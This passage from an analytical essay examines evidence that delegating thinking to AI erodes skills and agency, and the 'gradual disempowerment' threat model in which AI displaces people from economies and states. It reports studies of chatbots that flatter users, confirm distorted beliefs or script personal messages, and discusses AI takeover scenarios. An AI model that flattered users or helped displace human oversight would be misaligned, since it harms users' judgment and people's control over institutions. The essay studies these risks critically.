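Evidence from aircraft is more mixed. Bainbridge cites a 1981 study by Johannsen and Rouse in which pilots reported planning in more depth with an autopilot than without one when the emergency was in the aircraft itself. The researchers suggested that the autopilot left them free to think about other things. When the abnormal conditions were outside the aircraft, the pilots reported planning in less depth with the autopilot, presumably because it was dealing with the conditions for them. One plausible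 explanation is that the effect depended on whether the autopilot left the pilots a problem to work on.

A larger aim may also depend on the work people hand over, as a mathematician's ideas may depend on years of slow thinking. And people have to use the time they save for something. In an earlier piece quoted in The Dish's *The Cost Of Convenience* (2014), Wu complains that labour-saving technologies have failed to provide the promised free time.

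The direct evidence for step 5 is thin. Jun (2026), in *Are we offloading too much of our thinking to AI?*, discusses Ken Liu's short story "The Perfect Match", in which a man lets an assistant called Tilly choose his breakfast, music and dates, and no longer knows what he wants. She also repeats a friend's account of a startup founder who records all his conversations for an AI model to analyse and says he lets it do all his thinking. That account is hearsay, and the founder still had aims, since he was building a company to replace human engineers.

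People also have no single skill of forming aims that they exercise by filling in forms or writing reports. Most people in rich countries have never made their own clothes or grown much of their own food, yet they still want many things. Wu's story about charcoal also counts against step 5. Convenience stopped him from acting on his preference, but he still had the preference, which is why he complained.

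Two narrower versions of step 5 are easier to believe. The first is that particular skills give people particular aims. Sturt wrote that a master wheelwright kept an eye out for timber with the right curve for a shaft or another part of a waggon, even one he might not need for years. Somebody who orders the parts from a catalogue can walk past the same trees without wanting any of them. Similarly, a person who gives up writing may gradually stop having things she wants to write. She will still have other aims, but she will have lost some that she might have valued.

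Convenience can also weaken agency when people delegate the choosing itself. This isn't always harmful. Clark and Chalmers mention a waiter who knows a regular customer's favourite meals so well that he might count as holding some of the customer's desires. The customer loses nothing by letting him order, because he will notice if the meal is not what he wanted and can ask for something else next time. The man in Liu's story has given up that check because he believes that whatever Tilly suggests is scientifically proven to fit his taste. When a dinner or a date disappoints him, he has reason to doubt his own reaction before he doubts Tilly.

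## What studies show about people who delegate to AI

Tilly's user is fictional, but researchers have begun to test how readily real people accept a machine's answers and how much they learn with its help. Most experiments last about an hour and measure correct answers, so they test the early steps of the erosion argument better than its conclusion.

### Accepting a wrong answer

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer without forming one's own view to compare it with. They contrast this with cognitive offloading, in which a person gives a machine one defined task, such as a multiplication, and stays in control of the reasoning. They ran three experiments with 1,372 participants in total to see how often people surrender.

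The participants answered seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people first think it costs 10. Most participants could choose to consult a chatbot beside the questions, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Shaw and Nave had secretly instructed it to give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting one to others, with a short explanation each time.

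In the opening experiment, with 359 people in a laboratory, people without a chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles correctly. People with one solved 71.0% correctly when the chatbot was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles, and when it gave them a wrong answer, they followed it about 80% of the time.

Across all three experiments, when people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they adopted its answer 73.2% of the time. Orland's Ars Technica article, *“Cognitive surrender” leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*, reported that subjects accepted faulty AI reasoning "a whopping 73.2 percent of the time", without specifying that the figure excludes trials on which they didn't consult the chatbot. In the laboratory experiment, participants consulted the chatbot on 52.8% of the puzzles for which it had a wrong answer, and they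 adopted the wrong answer on about 42% of all such puzzles, including those on which they didn't consult it.

The correct reading of 73.2% still probably overstates how often people surrendered. The chatbot's wrong answers were ones that people are often tempted to give by themselves, and participants without a chatbot got more than half of the puzzles wrong. Shaw and Nave count someone as surrendering even if she thought of "10 cents" on her own before the chatbot gave the same answer. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% when the chatbot was wrong is a better measure of the harm, and it is smaller than the 25-point gain when the chatbot was right. On these figures, people would do better with the chatbot than without it as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time, assuming they consulted it equally often. The participants had no reason to expect sabotage, so relying on the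 chatbot was not foolish.

People with a chatbot were more confident in their answers than people without one (77% against 65%), although the chatbot was wrong about half the time. In a later experiment, people with a chatbot rated their confidence in each answer separately, and were no more confident when the chatbot was right than when it was wrong. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports the effect in its title even when the advice is wrong and people have an incentive to be accurate.

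Time limits and rewards changed the results but didn't remove the effect. With 30 seconds per puzzle, people did worse whether the chatbot was right or wrong. In another experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and found out immediately whether they were right. They rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the others, and followed correct advice slightly more often. So people can judge advice better when they are paid for correct answers and get immediate feedback. But they still followed wrong advice more than half the time, and everyday decisions rarely bring such quick feedback. A woman who takes a chatbot's career advice may wait years to find out whether it was good, and may never learn how the alternatives would have gone.

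Participants who trusted AI more followed more wrong answers. Trust was also the best predictor of how much Wheeler and colleagues' respondents wanted to delegate, so the people most eager to hand over a task may be among the least likely to notice the machine's mistakes. This is a guess that combines results from two different samples, and trick puzzles with a few cents at stake are an imperfect model for decisions people care about.

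### Answers and hints in the classroom

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran an experiment at a Turkish high school, published in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. Nearly a thousand students practised mathematics with ordinary GPT-4, with a version that gave hints instead of answers, or without AI. Ordinary GPT-4 raised students' grades during practice by 48%, and the hint-giving version raised them by 127%. On a later exam taken without AI, students who had practised with ordinary GPT-4 scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI, while students who had received hints scored about the same as the no-AI group. AEI's *AI works in education when it makes learning harder not easier* calls this contrast in some ways the most important finding.

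The comparison is strong because it was randomised, but the two versions differed in more than hints. The hint-giving version also had the correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes, while the ordinary GPT-4 often got the problems wrong, so some of the harm may have come from its errors. A current model would make far fewer mistakes on school problems, which removes that harm but gives students even less reason to do the work themselves. Christensen and Donohue (2024) describe their study, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, as a replication that confirmed the results. But they simulated the trial, and a simulation built to resemble an experiment can't provide independent evidence that the experiment's findings are true.

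In a later, larger study in Taipei, two of the same researchers and their colleagues ran a five-month Python course at ten high schools (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*). Every student had the same AI tutor, which held back answers until the student had made a substantial effort, and the platform disabled copying and pasting. Half the students worked through a fixed series of problems from easy to hard. For the other half, a program chose each problem's difficulty by estimating what the student already knew, partly from the student's conversations with the tutor. The students with personalised problems scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a written exam without AI.

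Both groups had an AI tutor, so the experiment measured the benefit of choosing problems well and can't show whether either group learned more than it would have without AI. Chung and colleagues analyzed only 770 of the 1,047 students who took part, excluding those who dropped out and those they suspected of cheating, among others. According to The Hechinger Report, an American education news outlet, the students were volunteers, many of them highly motivated, and beginners gained more than those who already knew some Python.

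A trial in Sierra Leone comes closer to testing the tutor itself. According to The Context's *DeepMind's Sierra Leone RCT* (2026), Google DeepMind randomised 1,763 students at 12 schools to test the Guided Learning mode of its Gemini chatbot. After eight weeks, students given the tutor scored 0.258 standard deviations higher in mathematics than the control group. The strongest students gained the most, the reverse of the pattern in Taipei, so it is too early to say whether such tutors will narrow or widen the gaps between students. DeepMind was testing its own product, but it registered its plan for the trial in advance, which limits how freely a company can pick flattering results.

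In a separate article, however, The Hechinger Report notes that students using AI tutors that withhold answers have not consistently learned more than students working without AI. There is stronger evidence that withholding answers prevents a loss in learning than that it produces a gain.

Outside of experiments, *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) links generative AI to less time spent on mathematics problems and poorer retention of what students studied. It argues that calculators, spreadsheets and search engines didn't cause this kind of harm because they left the reasoning to the student.

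### Programmers learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with or without an AI assistant. The tasks used Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that none of them had used before. The assistant, GPT-4o, could write the whole solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

The programmers with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 than those working alone. Shen and Tamkin call this 17%, although it is about 15% of the available points. On average, the programmers with AI learned less without finishing significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Those working alone had run into more errors and had to fix them, which is probably how they learned.

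People used the assistant in very different ways, and Shen and Tamkin sorted them into six groups by watching recordings of their screens:

| What the programmer did | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the assistant write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code | 7 | 22 | 65% |
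| Had the assistant write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Started with questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Kept asking the assistant to find and fix errors | 4 | 31 | 24% |

These groups all had the same assistant, so the design of the product can't explain why their scores differed. Learning seems to depend on whether the person does the thinking, and a tutor that gives hints is one way to make that happen. The two people at the top of the table let the machine write their code but still learned a great deal by questioning it afterwards. But two people is a very small sample, and they chose to work that way. Programmers who ask good questions may simply be better learners.

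The main result is more reliable than the table because participants were randomly assigned to work with or without the assistant, but it also has limits. The quiz came straight after the tasks, and participants were told to finish as fast as they could, which encourages people to delegate. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, describes them as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years. In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, Goedecke questions whether the paper should have been received as proof that AI makes people slower and dumber. It doesn't prove that, because the experiment found no significant difference in speed, and a lower score on a quiz about one library doesn't show a decline in general ability. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) finds signs that newer cohorts practise differently outside the laboratory, in a way consistent with using AI, but acknowledges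 that its data don't establish AI as the cause.

### Skills that people already had

The students and programmers failed to learn new skills, whereas Bainbridge's operators lost skills they already had. The best-known study of skill loss with AI, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025), examined records from four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system for spotting adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the system arrived, and in 22.4% of the patients they examined without AI in the three months after.

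The study compared different patients at different times, so something other than lost skill could explain the fall of six percentage points. Even with the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower share than before they had the system. Perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas to find, or the doctors were busier, since the centres did many more colonoscopies in the later period. Still, a fall this large would matter a great deal to patients, and 19 experienced doctors seem unlikely to have become worse by coincidence. The result is therefore a good reason to run a randomised trial, though it is weak evidence about how quickly skill decays.

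*Your Brain on ChatGPT*, a 2025 preprint by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, attracted far more attention, though its evidence is weaker. The researchers recorded the brain activity of 54 people who wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with neither. The ChatGPT group showed weaker connectivity between brain regions, and most of them could not quote a sentence from the essay they had just finished, possibly because they hadn't written much of it themselves.

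The bolder claim, that using ChatGPT builds up a lasting "cognitive debt", depends on a fourth session to which only 18 people returned. In that session, those who had used ChatGPT wrote without it, and those who had written alone used it. The ChatGPT users were writing alone for the first time in the study, while the others had already practised this in three sessions, so a difference between them need not mean that ChatGPT had harmed anyone. Other researchers have also criticised how the team analysed and reported the brain recordings. Given these problems, the study is best treated as a source of hypotheses.

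### What people ask Claude to decide

None of these experiments shows what people choose to delegate when nobody has set them a task. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not true to her values, or her actions don't fit those values. This definition captures agency much better than a quiz score does. Losing a skill doesn't count by itself, so in their view someone who has forgotten how to navigate by the stars but has GPS is no less empowered.

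Transcripts rarely reveal a person's values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. A conversation could distort someone's beliefs if Claude confirmed her suspicion that her family was spying on her. It could distort her value judgements if she relied on Claude to tell her whether she was a good person, or her actions if she had it script her side of a relationship. In some conversations, Claude wrote romantic messages word for word over 50 to 100 exchanges or more, and gave instructions such as waiting three or four hours before sending the next one.

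Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, about one in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer, though each appeared more than once in 10,000 conversations. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health, but in less than 1% of those about software development. Programming made up around 40% of the conversations, so the low average is a poor guide to the rate among people who use Claude mainly to discuss their private lives. The rates are also per conversation, so they don't measure how many users were affected.

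One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a more capable one rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. When Sharma and colleagues compared some of these ratings with human judgements, more than 95% fell within one level. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a program that called every conversation "mild" would be within one level for everything except the severe cases. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise. The difference between relationships and software is large enough that it would remain even if many ratings were wrong, but the exact figure for severe cases might change.

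Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, which has an interest in low rates, and outsiders can't check the conversations. But they published their classifier instructions so that other companies could run the same analysis, and several of their findings are unflattering. Among conversations that users rated, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not identify the cause, and the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed. Users also gave conversations with moderate or severe potential a thumbs-up more often than average. That is a problem if companies train chatbots on such ratings, and it is another reason to doubt that people's immediate preferences are a good guide to what they should delegate.

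Signs of actual harm were rarer than signs of potential harm. In 0.018% of conversations, users had acted on Claude's advice or sent messages it wrote, and then appeared to regret it. Some had sent these messages to partners or relatives and afterwards told Claude "it wasn't me". Their regret suggests a problem with having an AI write personal messages, but people also regret messages they wrote themselves, and they find it easier to disown one that went badly. If the partner had replied warmly, the sender might have felt that Claude had expressed exactly what she meant. The 0.018% figure could also be too low, because few people return to a chatbot to report regrets. In a further 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, in some cases ending relationships because of them, and most of these users expressed no regret.

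### Agency over months and years

The erosion argument is about changes in people over years, but none of these experiments lasted nearly that long. Shaw and Nave studied people for a single sitting, Shen and Tamkin for about an hour, and the Taipei course lasted five months. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately, so they couldn't see whether a person who began by asking for advice on one message ended up asking about all of them. Researchers would have to follow the same people for much longer to find out whether the effects accumulate, level off, or disappear as people learn when to trust the machine.

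A long experiment would be hard to run, because people who have AI tend to use it. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the participants told to work without AI used it anyway. After a stricter warning, about a quarter still did. Shen and Tamkin eventually moved to another recruitment platform and checked recordings of participants' screens, but nobody could monitor a control group that way for five years.

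Researchers would also need to measure something other than test scores. A mathematics exam shows whether a student can solve an equation a teacher gives her, but not whether she would ever set herself a problem. Persistence is closer to agency, and the April 2026 preprint *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* reports that AI help reduces it. A longer study could record how often people start something difficult that nobody asked them to do, whether they can explain an important decision a month later, and whether they take a task back when the machine does it badly. The results might not support the erosion argument, because someone who knows she can get help when she is stuck may give up on individual problems sooner and still begin more projects of her own.

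## Why individual choice may not keep people in charge

A woman could keep all her skills, write her own letters and question every ranking a chatbot gives her, and still lose her say in what happens to her country. Her employer, her government and the companies that supply her news all decide how much to automate. If they stop needing people like her, her careful habits won't give her any influence over them.

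Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how this could happen without a coup or a rogue machine. By gradual disempowerment they mean that people lose influence over institutions as AI replaces them in one role after another. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well, partly because they needed people's work, consent and attention.
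2. AI can increasingly replace all of these.
3. Competition rewards the companies and governments that replace people first.
4. Institutions that no longer need people have less reason to serve them, and people have less power to insist.
5. Economies, states and cultures shape one another, so a loss of influence over one makes it harder to keep influence over the others.
6. People could therefore lose their influence for good, though nobody chose that outcome.

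People steer institutions openly when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also influence institutions that need their work. A government may build schools because it needs engineers, whatever the voters want. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence matters more, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it. No modern society has yet done without its people's work, so the argument relies on indirect evidence from partial comparisons.

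### Wages, taxes and ideas

In the economy, people keep their influence mainly through wages. A shopper can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn money, and she can pay for it because somebody wants her work too. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and around 60% of GDP has gone to labour for over a century. If AI did the work, companies would still produce things for whoever had money, but most people would no longer earn it by working.

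Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two possible results. In relative disempowerment, people might be richer than today, through shares or a basic income, but have less and less effect on what the economy produces. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy until even necessities became hard to afford. Relative disempowerment is more plausible, because feeding everyone would take only a small part of a much larger economy.

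For the state, the mechanism is tax. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has reason to keep them productive and willing to pay. Rentier states, which get most of their income from oil or other resources, depend on their citizens less and tend to give them less say. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) also compares a future funded by taxes on AI with rentier states, naming Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman. It claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Those two governments spend heavily on their citizens but allow them little political power, which is closer to relative disempowerment. Norway is a counterexample, since it grew rich on oil and remained a democracy, probably because it was already one when it found the oil. Institutions that people build while they have leverage may therefore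 survive after they lose it.

Cultural ideas have needed people to carry them, which limits how harmful an idea can be and still spread. A sect that forbade its members to eat, for example, would soon die out. AI systems could produce and pass on ideas without that limit. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile persona that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Some of these, including Llama 3.1, easily adopt the same manner after a few lines of prompting. But much of the text spread because people found Sydney fascinating, so the example is only a hint of a culture that could do without a human audience.

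Relying on another institution to address one of these worries can raise a new worry. If wages disappear, for example, the state can tax AI profits and pay everyone an income, but people would then depend on the state for money just when it had stopped depending on them for revenue. In a later post, *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit complains that such replies keep moving the problem from one institution to the next. That criticism is fair when someone considers only one institution. It doesn't show that all institutions will fail together, because those that start out serving people could help one another continue to do so.

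### Two firms that both automate

Competition could make it hard for any one firm to keep people in charge, even if its managers want to. In the following invented example, two rival firms each decide whether to keep human judgment or automate it. Higher payoffs are better for the firm.

| | Firm B keeps human judgment | Firm B automates |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A keeps human judgment | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
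| Firm A automates | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B keeps its people, A gets 4 by automating and 3 by keeping its own. If B automates, A gets 2 by automating and 1 otherwise. A therefore does better by automating whatever B does, and B is in the same position. They end up with 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both kept their people. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the managers can't escape it alone even if they understand it.

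The illustration depends on both firms being worse off when both automate. If they got 3.5 each, they should go ahead, and when rivals adopt a cheaper method their customers usually benefit too. Anyone who thinks automation is such a trap has to explain why the shared result is worse. One reason, given in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026), is that employers save money immediately and only later find that nobody can maintain the systems they depend on. Another is that workers are also customers. A firm that dismisses its staff hardly reduces its own sales, but if every firm does so, they may all struggle to find buyers. Citizens could also lose influence even if both firms did very well, and the table doesn't include that loss.

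Employers show signs of feeling this pressure. According to *A Rational Optimist View Of Preventing Agency Decay*, a newsletter essay, the American power company AES used AI agents to cut an audit from fourteen days to one hour. The essay also cites a Stanford report on businesses using AI, which found the largest typical productivity gain where AI handled more than 80% of the work and people reviewed only exceptions. These figures are second-hand, and the Stanford report still recommends human review where the stakes are high. Even so, a manager who has profited from automating most of a process will probably ask whether the remaining people are needed. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) predicts, based on argument rather than measurements, that institutions will come to treat human deliberation as an expensive bottleneck and remove it.

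People can lose influence before anyone loses a job. Sharma and colleagues expect people to face competition from teams of humans and AI before they face it from AI agents working alone. If the people on the winning teams mostly adopt the AI's judgments, the work may stop reflecting human values even while people still do some of it.

### Owners, voters and loyal advisers

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, one of the fullest critiques, accepts that wages may disappear but argues that people would still control the economy because they own the capital and could have AI systems invest it for them. If AIs earned nothing, all income would go to human owners, and if AIs earned income, governments could tax it at more than 50%. The critic thinks the likely danger is that a few people end up with most of the power, and guesses that an outcome where every human loses power, even though AI systems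 do what people want, is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

This is a good objection to the claim that humanity as a whole would lose control, but someone who owns no shares would lose her influence either way. In the discussion below the critique, defenders of the paper reply that property also depends on a state willing to protect it. A worker who loses her savings can live on her wages, but in an economy without wages she might have nothing to live on. Owning the old assets may not be enough to keep power either. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, who were in a strong position when the Industrial Revolution began but lost power to entrepreneurs.

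One participant, who co-wrote the paper, adds that Britain still collects taxes in the name of a king who has almost no say in how the government spends them. Another participant objects that kings did not lose their powers quietly. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later monarchs gave way partly because they knew what might happen if they didn't. The history of monarchy therefore supports the claim that formal power can become empty, but counts against the idea that the powerful would let this happen without a fight.

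*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, responds to the worry about disempowerment by noting that people will still be able to elect representatives and regulate AI. People don't have to be useful to the economy to vote. Retired people, for example, do little paid work, but democracies spend a great deal on them, partly because they vote. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that politicians might come to rely on AI to draft laws and even to find out what the law is, in which case elections would continue but matter less.

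*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also warns that formal authority could outlast real influence. But it counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost both their influence and every realistic means of getting it back. A country hasn't reached that point if its voters can still remove the government and the government can still replace its AI systems. The claim that the loss would be irreversible is the weakest part of the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. The loss would probably be irreversible only if AI had taken over policing and the army as well as most of the work.

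Loyal AI advisers might strengthen people's position. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that truthful AI systems could warn leaders that they were about to lose control, and that everyone could have an AI to represent their political interests. It adds that people are often selfish and incompetent, so handing decisions to a well-aligned AI might be better than keeping them.

Kulveit responds by asking whom such an AI would serve. Companies and governments build the most capable systems, and there is no obvious reason those systems would be loyal to a private citizen. An AI loyal to the state as an institution could leave officials merely approving its proposals, while one loyal to the president personally would bring the country closer to dictatorship. The argument is convincing for the AI that governments use but less so for the advice available to citizens, because even a moderately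 honest chatbot could help a voter understand a bill she would never have read.

But people may not want honest advice. Trying to make the best case for the paper, the critic imagines companies selling flattering AI because customers prefer it. Claude's users rated conversations that risked distorting their beliefs or judgments above average, which is some evidence for this preference.

### Law, conviction and resistance

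Institutions sometimes serve people they don't need. Schools teach severely disabled children who will never pay taxes, because voters and teachers believe those children are entitled to an education and the law guarantees it. Such convictions can protect those who have no leverage, but the treatment of animals suggests that this protection tends to weaken when it becomes expensive. Many countries have laws against cruelty to animals, which can't strike or vote, but still allow factory farming because people like cheap meat.

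In *Gradual Empowerment?* (Marginal Revolution, 2025), the economist Tyler Cowen asks when humans were ever in control. His question fits the paper better than he suggests, because Kulveit and colleagues think institutions have served people largely without anyone controlling them. Cowen's main objection is that AIs in different countries are unlikely to collude against humans, so he expects checks and balances to last. But the two firms in the table don't collude, and they end up with 2 each because they can't agree to hold back. His objection is stronger against predictions of a coordinated AI takeover.

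A more damaging criticism is that the paper leaves out the opposition such changes would provoke. Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that the paper's feedback loops only ever make things worse, and that the society it describes slides towards catastrophe without serious resistance. In his view, people respond to what they think a technology will do to them as well as to what it does, so fear of losing control could cause strikes, new laws or political conflict long before they lost it. The Fields medallists' letter of protest, which came within days of OpenAI's announcement, is a small example.

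Jedlička is right that this makes a smooth, unopposed decline less likely, but the opposition could still lose. Strikes are powerful when employers need workers, and protests are powerful partly because the police and soldiers facing them may refuse to use force. If AI replaces the workers, police and soldiers, opponents would lose two of their best means of resistance. People who want limits therefore have more power to get them now than they would after most of the replacement had happened.

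Critics also point out that a gradual problem gives people time to learn and respond. Kulveit and colleagues propose measures that could give warning, including the share of major company decisions that AI makes, how much money AI spends without supervision, and whether laws are becoming too complicated for people to follow. These measures would be worth having even if the paper's prediction is wrong, and they would help settle the disagreement, which now rests mostly on general reasoning about incentives.

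### Limits that people set together

A shared rule can change the two firms' choice. Automating gains a firm 1 point whatever the other does, so a penalty of more than 1 point would make both prefer to keep human judgment. They would then get 3 each, and neither would incur the penalty. But if a firm that automated alone got 10 instead of 4, the penalty would have to be more than 7, and the firm would have far more reason to hide its automation or move abroad.

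Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting AI ownership of assets, and taxing AI revenue to support people and human work. But they expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because the incentive to get around a limit grows with the value lost by obeying it. A country that adopted these limits alone might protect its citizens' influence at home but lose influence to countries that didn't.

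The design of a tax on AI affects how much people depend on the state. Under the token-tax proposal, governments would tax AI based on tokens, the small units of text that language models process. The proposal argues that governments should pass such laws while they still have reasons to care about citizens. If people received the money as an annual payment, they would depend on the state's continued goodwill. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests giving everyone a sum to invest and letting them spend only the returns. People would then have an income of their own that the government wouldn't have to approve again every year. They would still rely on the state to protect their property, but governments usually find it harder to confiscate savings than to cut a benefit.

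However, an income doesn't replace influence over one's own life. The economist Daron Acemoglu argues in the abstract of a talk at the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research centre, that agency is a fundamental value. He thinks it is threatened by a narrow emphasis on analytical skills and college education, and by a related approach to technology that sidelines people. He argues that together these have widened the gaps in income, status and political voice between workers with and without degrees. If he is right, a generous basic income would repair only part of the damage.

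Acemoglu's alternative is AI that complements workers. A program could, for example, help an electrician diagnose a fault she has never seen and leave the decision and the repair to her. Complementary AI would also protect workers' leverage, because employers would still need them. But it is difficult to keep AI complementary, because a company that can use next year's model to replace the electrician will be tempted to do so, whatever the program's designers intended.

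Governments could begin by removing costs that push employers towards machines. Kulveit and colleagues note that human labour comes with minimum wages, safety standards, social security contributions and income tax, while AI has few equivalent costs. Treating people and machines more equally would not force any firm to employ anyone, so it is easier to defend than a ban. It would not help where machines were far cheaper even on equal terms.

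The essay on AI and grief in Social Europe argues that restraint needs commitment because the benefits of AI come before the harm. It compares people tempted by AI to Odysseus, who had himself tied to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. The comparison fits a writer who decides to work without a chatbot until noon better than it fits a national law, because Odysseus asked to be tied up, while a law also binds people who never agreed to it.

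The essay also compares AI to performance-enhancing drugs, a comparison that is helpful for some activities and misleading for others. Sprinters compete for places, so if they all take drugs, they are all harmed and nobody gains an advantage. The same is largely true of students who compete for university places with polished essays, and of companies that use AI to lobby against each other. But if every hospital adopts a better test for cancer, more patients survive, even though no hospital gains on its rivals. Shared limits therefore make most sense where people are mainly competing for position.

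### What limits would cost

Limiting what machines do could mean giving up large benefits. A rule that kept forecasting tools out of bail hearings might leave people in jail who could safely have gone home, and a rule requiring human doctors to do work that machines do better could lead to deaths. *Gradual Disempowerment* offers little guidance on how to weigh such losses against the influence that a limit protects. Limits are also politically hard to keep, because people who lose a benefit can often say exactly what they lost, while the people a limit protects may never know they needed it. For the same reason, those who propose limits have a duty to show that the danger is real.

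Limits can be paternalistic too. It would be hard to justify protecting a taxpayer's agency by forbidding her to let a machine fill in her return. Limits on powerful institutions are easier to defend. For example, a rule that a minister must be able to explain a decision mostly protects other people from a minister who would find it convenient to leave the decision to a machine.

Even a successful law to preserve jobs might not preserve workers' influence. Workers have leverage because production stops when they strike. If a company employs people only because the law requires it, a strike would not stop production. Such a law might still help workers keep their skills and their sense of being useful, and it would leave somebody able to take the work back from machines. But it would not make companies depend on workers again, and the first premise of *Gradual Disempowerment* relies on that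 dependence.

Someone also has to decide where to set the limits, and everyone who might do so has a stake in the answer. Lawyers who warn against machine advice may be protecting their clients, or protecting fees that poor clients can't afford. Governments could use rules against harmful AI content to control what citizens read, and Kulveit and colleagues warn that giving the state such power could weaken democratic accountability. The newsletter essay *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* treats the danger as serious but describes all the known solutions as horrible.

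Limits don't have to cover everything, though, and some seem to require less sacrifice than others. For example, a country could require that human officers, not autonomous machines, decide whether to use force against a crowd. Officers could then still refuse an order to use force, a check that has mattered in many revolutions. The rule would give up some efficiency and might put officers in danger. But police forces don't compete with foreign police forces the way armies and companies compete with their rivals, so a country could adopt the rule without waiting for anyone else to agree.

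## How visions of the future with AI carry values

Whether a country wants human officers to decide about the use of force depends partly on the future its people hope for. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, among others, have published essays about the future they hope for. These essays contain both forecasts and values, but only the forecasts can be checked against later events. Some of the values are easy to find because the writer argues for them. The writer doesn't discuss others, and a reader who finds the future appealing may accept them without noticing.

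### Asserting, implying and presupposing

Suppose a mayor publishes a plan in which, by 2040, nobody in her town spends more than ten minutes a day travelling. She asserts that journeys will be short, and implies that shops and offices will be close to people's homes or that people will go out less. She also presupposes that travelling is a waste of time, since otherwise it isn't clear why anyone should welcome the plan. A woman who reads novels on a forty-minute train ride, or a boy who likes walking home with his friends, could believe every forecast and still be sorry to see it come true.

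A presupposed value is one that the writer doesn't argue for but needs if the future is to look good. A denial test can help to find such values:

1. Describe the future in plain terms, without words like "flourishing".
2. Name a value the writer may be relying on.
3. Suppose that value is mistaken, and change nothing else about the future.
4. Ask whether the future still looks good.

If it looks much worse, the vision depends on the value, and the reader can go back and check whether the writer defended it.

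A plan can depend on a value without being flawed. A plan to wipe out malaria depends on the value of health, which few would dispute. The test can also miss a value. If the mayor's plan would also halve road deaths, it would still look good to someone who loves trains, and a reader who denied only one value at a time might not notice how little the mayor values travel. The third step has to change a value and leave the facts alone, because doubting that the town could manage ten-minute journeys is an objection to the plan's feasibility rather than its values.

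### Imaginaries and manifestos

Some visions spread well beyond the people who wrote them. In 2009 Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim, who study the place of science in society, introduced the term "sociotechnical imaginary" in a comparison of nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. In their account, American officials imagined the state as a regulator that keeps a dangerous technology contained, while South Korean officials imagined the atom as a means of national development. Jasanoff later defined an imaginary as a vision of a desirable future, attainable through science and technology, that people hold collectively, act out in public and stabilise through institutions. One executive's essay can become part of an imaginary when ministries and companies plan around it. Its values are then harder to see because they are built into budgets and rules.

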